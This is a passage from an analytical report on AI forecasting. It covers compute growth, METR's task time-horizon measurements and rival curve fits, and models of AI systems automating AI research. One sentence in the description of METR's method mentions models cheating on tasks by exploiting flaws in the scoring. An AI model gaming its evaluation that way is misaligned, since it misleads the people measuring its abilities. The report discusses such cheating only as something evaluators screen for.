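Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation is the research equation from earlier, with experimental compute in place of researchers. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Both the time horizon and total research compute grew at constant rates from about 2019 to 2025, so within this model F has to be a power law. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

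As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained in nearly the same way, so they differed mainly in compute. A single slope fitted both families well, and it implies that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They called the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

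For the future they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They compared the result with the old trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

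A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after it begins. If the time horizon doubles every seven months and the pace then halves, each remaining doubling takes seven months longer. A milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives three and a half years late. The last row of the table covers the case where the benefit of extra compute shrinks as compute grows. There were hints of this in the largest Llama and Qwen models.

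The forecast depends heavily on Whitfill and colleagues' stated assumption that compute is the only bottleneck in research on algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up such research without extra hardware. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. Adding AI systems that work as researchers could change the forecast a lot.

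The historical data also can't establish the causal link, because any input that grew steadily from 2019 to 2025 would look proportional to the time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected a milder effect, with companies partly making up for slower compute growth by investing more in algorithms. Making up for it this way may be harder if some efficiency gains appear only at large scale.

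A later study gives a reason to doubt strict proportionality. From August to October 2026, METR examined the work of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If that holds up, models can improve faster without compute growing faster, and a forecast based on compute alone may predict that advances will arrive later than they do.

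### How long the input can keep growing

Growth in compute has not slowed so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The data centres OpenAI uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Chips also became more efficient, so OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

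Part of this growth can't continue, because the leading companies are taking a larger share of the world's supply. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after about five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. This could happen slightly sooner, because the industry's compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year of data.

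The industry's own growth depends on capital spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly what Epoch AI had projected in February. The same trend leads to $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027, which is almost 1% of the world's current yearly output. If spending then grew by 70% a year, its recent rate, it would reach almost 5% of that output in 2030 and almost 14% in 2032. Spending would have to more than double every year for frontier compute to keep growing fourfold a year without taking a larger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

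Money is not yet the binding limit on compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that the big cloud companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would need savings or outside funding. It also includes an August study of Anthropic, which concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Revenue is growing about as fast as compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year before.

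Electricity and construction limit the growth of computing power more than money does. OpenAI expects a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, it would require about ten more than at the end of 2025, at roughly $38 billion each. In posts reprinted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts that no single data centre will be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, with a return to trend by early 2028. The largest site could stay about the same size for a year without total compute growing more slowly, because companies can build several sites at once.

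Chip supply has been tight, but manufacturers are expanding it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the shortages in 2025 were in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Shipments of Google's own chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* still forecasts a shortage soon if present trends continue, which would raise prices for the best models and shift everyday users to smaller ones.

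The effect of slower growth on output is easy to work out if equal multiples of compute keep bringing equal gains, as they did in chess:

| Growth in compute | Conditions | Time for a tenfold increase | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | Leading companies keep their recent rate | 1.7 years | 100% |
| 2.2-fold a year | Capital spending grows 70% a year and chips become 30% more cost-effective | 2.9 years | 57% |
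| 1.3-fold a year | Spending stays flat and only the chips improve | 8.8 years | 19% |

Growth would take years to slow to the rate in the last row, because even flat spending keeps adding chips to the existing stock. The table also leaves out better algorithms, which would raise all three rates. For that reason, Epoch AI expects no "wall" in 2029 even if compute slows.

The middle row is close to what Ord expects and, based on the spending figures, could describe the years around 2028 to 2031. Before then, the leading companies can still grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Much later, continued growth would push capital spending to an implausible share of the economy unless AI had greatly enlarged the economy. As with research budgets, a slowdown would appear in orders for chips and power before it affected test scores.

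## The length of tasks AI can complete: three curves through the same points

Computing power is an input to AI progress, and many forecasters measure the output with METR's time horizon. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. For the best models, this grew from a few seconds in 2019 to about 12 hours in early 2026. An exponential, an S-curve and a superexponential curve can all fit most of these measurements closely, but they give very different forecasts for the next few years.

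### From test results to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The suite it used in early 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays skilled professionals to try the tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. An AI model with suitable tools attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

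METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β (log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. METR originally estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. On a curve through those two points, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

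These percentages average over tasks with very different success rates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, and models usually finish several times faster. METR bases these times on contractors who are new to the project. An employee who already knew the code would often need less time.

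### The measurements so far

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The first five figures in the table come from that release.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
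| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The growth rate depends on where the trend starts. METR found a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, or about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold growth a year. Part of the faster recent growth comes from METR's switch to a larger task suite. On the old suite, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. The larger suite lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

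On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical technique that keeps fitted values from becoming too extreme. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put the effect at up to 20% for recent models. The January figures are therefore somewhat too high, but the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

The suite then ran short of hard tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. The lengths of the long tasks are also mostly estimates, because people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

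METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. Those numbers have passed through two publications, but they fit the earlier series. Growth from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in early September implies a doubling about every four months.

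### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to their horizons:

h(d) = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

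Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and position of the curve. METR had claimed that a fit of this kind places the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit placed it in the past, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Since horizons are in minutes, the typical errors were about 5 minutes and 18 minutes.

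They also offer an explanation for why growth has looked exponential. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

The first, b, is the base ability a model gets from more data and a larger size. The second, r, is the ability to reason, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was already levelling off when developers added reasoning, and reasoning kept the total rising.

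Multiplying S-curves produces something close to an exponential for a while. If two abilities each grow like e^x at first, their product grows like e^(2x). Once the first levels off, the product grows only like e^x, and once both level off, the product stops growing. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. Growth slows a little each time an ability reaches its limit, and the product flattens after the last one unless a new ability appears.

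The theorem implies that growth slows when base ability levels off, which doesn't match the record well, because METR's doubling time got shorter after 2024. The fitted model avoids this problem by letting reasoning improve at its own, faster rate.

### Why the S-curve fitted so well

The comparison favored the S-curve. It has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two, so it can fit any set of points more closely. Ge and colleagues also scored both curves on the same 15 models they had used for the fit. A low error on such a test shows that a curve is flexible enough to describe past results, which is much easier than predicting results for models left out of the fit.

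The scale used to measure errors matters even more. The sum of squared errors in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. A curve that puts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 150 minutes, instead of the 173 that METR measured on its old suite, is wrong by only 13% but adds a squared error of 529. A curve that puts GPT-4 at one second, instead of the original estimate of 5.4 minutes, adds only 29.

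The S-curve behaves much like the second example. A logistic curve with an inflection on 6 June 2025, a ceiling of 200 minutes and a value of 173 minutes on 19 November gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 1.3 seconds, which is roughly 250 times too low. That miss adds very little to the error measure.

METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a given percentage error counts equally at every length. The line has to fit the data from both 2019 and 2025, so it misses the latest points by more minutes. Neither choice is wrong in itself. A forecaster who thinks only recent progress is informative might prefer a method that gives the newest models more weight, but she would then be estimating a ceiling from about five points.

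METR rejects the logistic curve because it saw no slowing in the data, and because early measurements can't determine the level at which the curve will flatten, as Sandberg and colleagues also found.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison with METR's curve unfair because the methods minimise different errors, and they say that nobody has validated the assumption that abilities multiply. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible. They say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive.

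### What the next models showed

Ge and colleagues dated their preprint 9 February 2026, but their data don't include Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model they used. METR had already added Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite.

METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the fitted curve must have been near 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June. The curve's ceiling is twice that, about 200 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was well above that ceiling, although its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling.

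Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, is a better test. The exponential forecasts below start from Opus 4.5, which came out 73 days earlier. The March correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the corrected horizon for Opus 4.5 should be between 256 and 320 minutes. The table uses both ends of that range.

| Curve | Forecast from 320 minutes | Forecast from 256 minutes |
|---|---|---|
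| Doubling every 196 days | 6.9 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 7.8 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 9.4 hours | 7.5 hours |

The logistic curve sketched above gives about 3.1 hours for the same date, while METR measured about 12 hours. Raising the curve's estimate by 55%, the largest increase in any model's estimate under METR's new suite, gives only 4.9 hours.

Every curve was too low, but the exponentials may have missed only by chance. The new model's 12 hours (720 minutes) was still within the 95% interval for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which ran from 170 to 729 minutes. One result this uncertain can't distinguish a doubling time of 131 days from one of 89.

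It can count as evidence against the simple S-curve, and Mythos Preview is clearer evidence. The bottom of that model's interval, 8.5 hours, is above the S-curve's ceiling even after the 55% increase. If growth in the time horizon follows a logistic curve, its inflection point came after June 2025.

The two-part model did better because it agreed closely with METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. If METR's seven-month line passed near GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, both curves would have reached about six and a half hours by then. The two-part model put reasoning at the midpoint of its S-curve in June and had base ability almost flat, so the horizon could roughly double once more, to about 13 hours, or 20 on the newer suite. A 40-hour working week for GPT-6 Astra would be twice the 20-hour figure. This comparison depends on a second-hand figure and a change of tasks, so the evidence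 against the two-part model is weaker than the evidence against the simple curve. A model with a third S-curve, for a technique that has only just appeared, would fit all of these results.

### Four shapes that the data can't separate

A Bayesian reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong reached a similar conclusion using a different method, borrowed from educational testing. It used METR's results up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The method estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as is done for students and exam questions. Tasks that take people longer are harder on average, but the method allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty.

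Tasks of the same length differed a lot in how hard they were for AI models. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. METR's logistic curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

The author then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. One was a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth of the time horizon. A quadratic and a power law both curved upwards, and the fourth shape levelled off. All four fit the results almost equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points on a logarithmic scale, with overlapping uncertainties.

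The four shapes gave very different forecasts. The one that levelled off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three always would eventually. Under an equal mixture of the two upward curves, models reach an 80% horizon of 125 years of human work in about April 2031, about 1.7 years earlier than under the straight line.

Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original study, replied that the reanalysis had left out METR's older data, which goes back to 2019. He expected the straight line and a slightly upward-curving power law to fit the full record best. When the reanalysis's author added the older models, the scores differed by only about three points. The full record also showed a kink in 2024 that no single smooth curve fit well.

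The near tie is less surprising than it looks, because the method let each AI model deviate from the curve by its own random amount. A curve could therefore pass some distance from a model's results and still fit them. Predicting a few left-out results from a known model is also much easier than predicting the results of a model that doesn't exist yet. The reanalysis shows that past results don't settle the curve's shape, so how much weight a forecaster gives each shape will depend mostly on her view of what causes progress.

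### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record and scored them on the later data, then added one observation to the early part and repeated this. Before looking at the results, Epoch chose errors within six months of the last fitted point as the main score.

They applied the test to four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's own index of general capability, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. The best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast.

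WeirdML showed no speedup, and a single straight line predicted it best. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers.

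Epoch AI's test gives little information about a coming plateau because none of the eight curves had a ceiling. The quadratic could bend only upwards. The two broken lines allowed for a slower pace after the break, but the pace they showed was faster. This is good evidence against a slowdown in the years covered, but it can't rule out an S-curve that bends later.

Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues agree that reasoning models explain the recent speed, but they disagree about what follows. If the faster trend continues, horizons will keep doubling every three or four months. If reasoning is a single technique with its own limit, growth will slow once developers have exploited it. Ord's argument that there is limited room for more reinforcement learning is a reason to expect a slowdown, though developers have found new techniques before and may do so again.

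### The argument for superexponential growth

A single jump to a faster line is different from growth that keeps accelerating. The main argument for acceleration is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the one before. Someone who can write a short program may lack most of what it takes to run a week-long project, such as planning, keeping records and recovering from mistakes. But someone who can run a one-year project could probably run a two-year one. If this pattern holds and ability improves at a steady rate, the horizon's doubling time shrinks.

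People also have no obvious maximum horizon, since they can pursue a project for decades and hand it on to others. An AI system that matched people on tasks of every length would therefore have an infinite horizon on METR's scale. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible, the time horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point.

The difference is small at first. Suppose the horizon is now one working week and takes four months to double. It reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches a working year after about 18 months. Reaching 125 working years takes 50 months with a constant doubling time and 29 months with a shrinking one.

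There are good reasons to give the argument for accelerating growth little weight over the next two or three years. The claim about infinite horizons concerns the end of the process and doesn't show that acceleration has begun at horizons of hours or days. Long projects also bring difficulties that METR's self-contained tasks don't, such as late feedback, changing goals and the need for several people to cooperate. Training is harder too, because one attempt at a month-long task uses far more computation than one at an hour-long task, so developers get fewer attempts for the same money. Finally, reasoning models are a likely cause of the speedup since 2024, and a forecaster who also treats that speedup as evidence of continuing acceleration is counting it twice.

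People misjudge acceleration from short records as easily as they misjudge ceilings. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, included a superexponential line that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 scored 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the line. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the line projected.

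### Choosing the vertical axis

All three curves are based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans represents the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting the relation between human time and difficulty take any smooth shape. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

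GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes in February 2025, an average of one doubling every 174 days. Most of that increase was in the range where doublings are easier. From there to Opus 4.5, the average was 113 days per doubling, even though each doubling in that range is harder. So uneven difficulty can't explain the speedup, and correcting for it would make the later progress look faster relative to the earlier progress.

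Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) treated those times as uncertain and also considered people's failed attempts, which METR ignores. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every task length by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

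Gregory Lewis makes a more fundamental objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Nobody has a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement in AI, the way one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat at any temperature. Test scores can usually show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so in his view they can't establish whether AI is improving exponentially or levelling off.

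The same progress can produce different curves. Suppose the tasks in some job have a median length of four hours, and one standard deviation in length is a factor of four. As an AI system's horizon grows from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64 hours, the share of tasks shorter than the horizon rises from 16% to 50% to 84% to 98%. The horizon grows exponentially, while the share of tasks follows an S-curve that is nearly complete.

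Lewis's objection is strongest against claims about AI capability in general. A forecaster can still ask when a model will complete half of METR's 40-hour tasks, because that question has a definite answer whatever scale is used. But she needs separate evidence about what such a model could do at work.

### Test tasks and real research

Some of that evidence now comes from AI companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam compared their internal records with the benchmark trend. He found that AI agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the equivalent task length was about 9 minutes. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long. Naam concluded that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large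 and growing.

METR had not measured the benchmark horizons in this comparison, so Naam estimated them using a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's capability index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. He also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

Part of the gap comes from measuring people differently. METR times contractors who are new to the material, and someone who knows the field well might be up to ten times as fast. If the company records are based on such an expert, and that expert is ten times as fast, only about a threefold or fourfold gap remains. Some of that gap is probably real, because METR reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

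OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks can be used to check the growth rate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they rose substantially between March and October 2026. The last two rows of the table come from applying METR's logistic formula to those rates, with each group of tasks assigned the geometric midpoint of its time range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

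| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely changed, which is consistent with Naam's claim that real-world progress is far slower than the benchmarks suggest. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is only somewhat slower than METR's trend. Naam's claim therefore depends on using the 80% threshold.

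The 80% threshold is also harder to estimate. Two groups of tasks determine both curves, and neither has a success rate near 80%, so the last row extrapolates far beyond the data. Tasks that no system could complete add to the difficulty. If 15% of requests fail because the instructions are unclear, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The Bayesian reanalysis found a similar sensitivity in METR's own data, where results from two reasonable definitions of the 80% horizon differed about tenfold.

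OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). The trend in success rates would understate progress if staff began to hand over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid requests that usually fail. The type of work matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but on only 25% of requests to write software for running finished models.

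Google has published a similar chart for only one period, which isn't yet enough to calculate a growth rate. Anthropic's internal index rises quickly, but METR cautions that it consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

METR's November report also included tasks that require judgment. In one, AI models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Because no model succeeded at the second task, it doesn't yet provide a trend to extend.

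## AI systems that do AI research

Chip companies kept Moore's law going by hiring more researchers, because denser chips could not do the research. AI systems may eventually do the work of AI researchers. Each improved system would then do some of the research needed to build the next, so research effort would no longer depend only on hiring and budgets.

### One parameter for both expectations

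Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. If a new program does the same work with half the computing power, A has doubled. Let R be the research input. A simple version of the research equation is

growth rate of A = k R^r / A

where k is a constant. More research raises the growth rate, and diminishing returns mean that a higher A lowers it. In a fuller version, the A on the bottom has an exponent of its own, which sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Here this difficulty exponent is 1.

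While people do the research, R grows as fast as companies can hire and spend. If R grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at r times that rate. With r at 1.3, a research input that doubles every year eventually makes efficiency double 1.3 times a year. So r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and an economist can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of R.

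Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k A^(r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the extra research and the extra difficulty cancel out, and efficiency grows exponentially. Otherwise each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before:

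| Time taken, if the first doubling takes 1 unit | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1.23 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Fifth doubling | 2.3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Tenth doubling | 6.5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| All ten doublings | 30 | 10 | 4.7 |

At r = 1.3, any number of doublings takes at most about 5.3 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 32 months. At r = 0.7, progress continues indefinitely but keeps slowing.

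Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made r the centre of the debate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean accelerating progress on fixed hardware. They give R an exponent of 1 and set the difficulty exponent to 1/r, so at r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the simpler version. The threshold is still r = 1. Their version is more realistic above that threshold, because in the simpler one, doubling the number of researchers at r = 1.3 makes progress 2.5 times as fast.

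Progress that is slowing can still be fast at first. If full automation shortens the first doubling to a month, their version with r = 0.7 gives about a 30-fold improvement in just under a year.

### What the simple model leaves out

Better software can get only so much out of a fixed set of chips, so any acceleration must end, and r falls towards zero as software approaches that limit. Nobody knows how far current software is from the limit.

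Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, adds that growth can become infinite by a finite date only if the time needed to design, train and test each new generation of AI shrinks toward zero. If this always takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 generations a year, and progress stays finite however large each step is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore gives the delay a separate parameter from the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty.

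The delay matters because the largest training runs take months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. With a 30-fold gain, developers could train a system in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much computing power. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

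The model also treats software as a single thing that AI improves evenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven improvement could produce a temporary spurt. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they make that stage 100 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by slightly less than half. Progress then stalls until someone improves the other stage.

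Some omissions make the model too pessimistic. Companies would probably keep buying chips, and better AI could earn them the money to buy more.

### Estimating r from past software

Eth and Davidson estimated r mainly from work by Epoch AI, which compared how fast software efficiency grew in several fields with how fast the number of researchers grew.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
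| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn a task) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 3.5 |

They considered image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI. Its 90% range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best evidence doesn't establish that r is above 1. The true uncertainty is larger, because a count of researchers doesn't capture changes in their ability or in the computers they use.

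Efficiency estimates leave out gains from techniques applied after the main training, which Eth and Davidson thought might raise r by up to a factor of two, and entirely new abilities, which might double it again. With these adjustments, their best guess for r was 1 to 4. They lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year.

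These adjustments are judgements, and each is larger than the gap between 1.4 and 1. Bloom and colleagues' chip data imply an r of about 5, but better chips don't automatically add to the workforce that designs them.

### Whether research needs more chips

The largest correction is for the computing power that experiments need, since AI researchers test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

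Suppose progress depends equally on researchers and experiments, so that R is the square root of the product of their numbers. If efficiency gains multiply only the researchers, R grows with the square root of A, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. If the same gains also multiply the number of experiments, by reducing the resources each one needs, R grows in proportion to A again, and the threshold returns to 1.

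Eth and Davidson expect experiments to need less compute. If a new method let researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Companies can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. But if an idea helps only in the largest runs, small experiments won't reveal it. It is hard to tell from past data how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, because the numbers of researchers and chips increased together. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

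There is evidence that many past improvements depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which training methods became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. If compute stopped growing, similar discoveries might bring smaller gains.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to explain the resulting bias. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 operations, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. But the company could test the 2026 methods with 10^25 operations. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain at a fixed scale is only 2.5-fold, which is the relevant figure when hardware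 is fixed.

Measured in logarithms, the gain at fixed scale is 24% smaller, which would lower an r of 1.3 to about 1.0. But Davidson thinks the real effect is small, because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, and compute grows little in that time. Only the companies have the data to check this, and even a small correction matters for an estimate so close to the threshold.

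Researchers may also have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build such models. If their stock of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the scale those chips allow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore concludes that scale-dependent methods can support an argument for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the forecasting model.

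### Whether a million AI researchers do a million times the work

Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback loop with AI systems that write research papers. At first, one AI writes a paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. Each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before.

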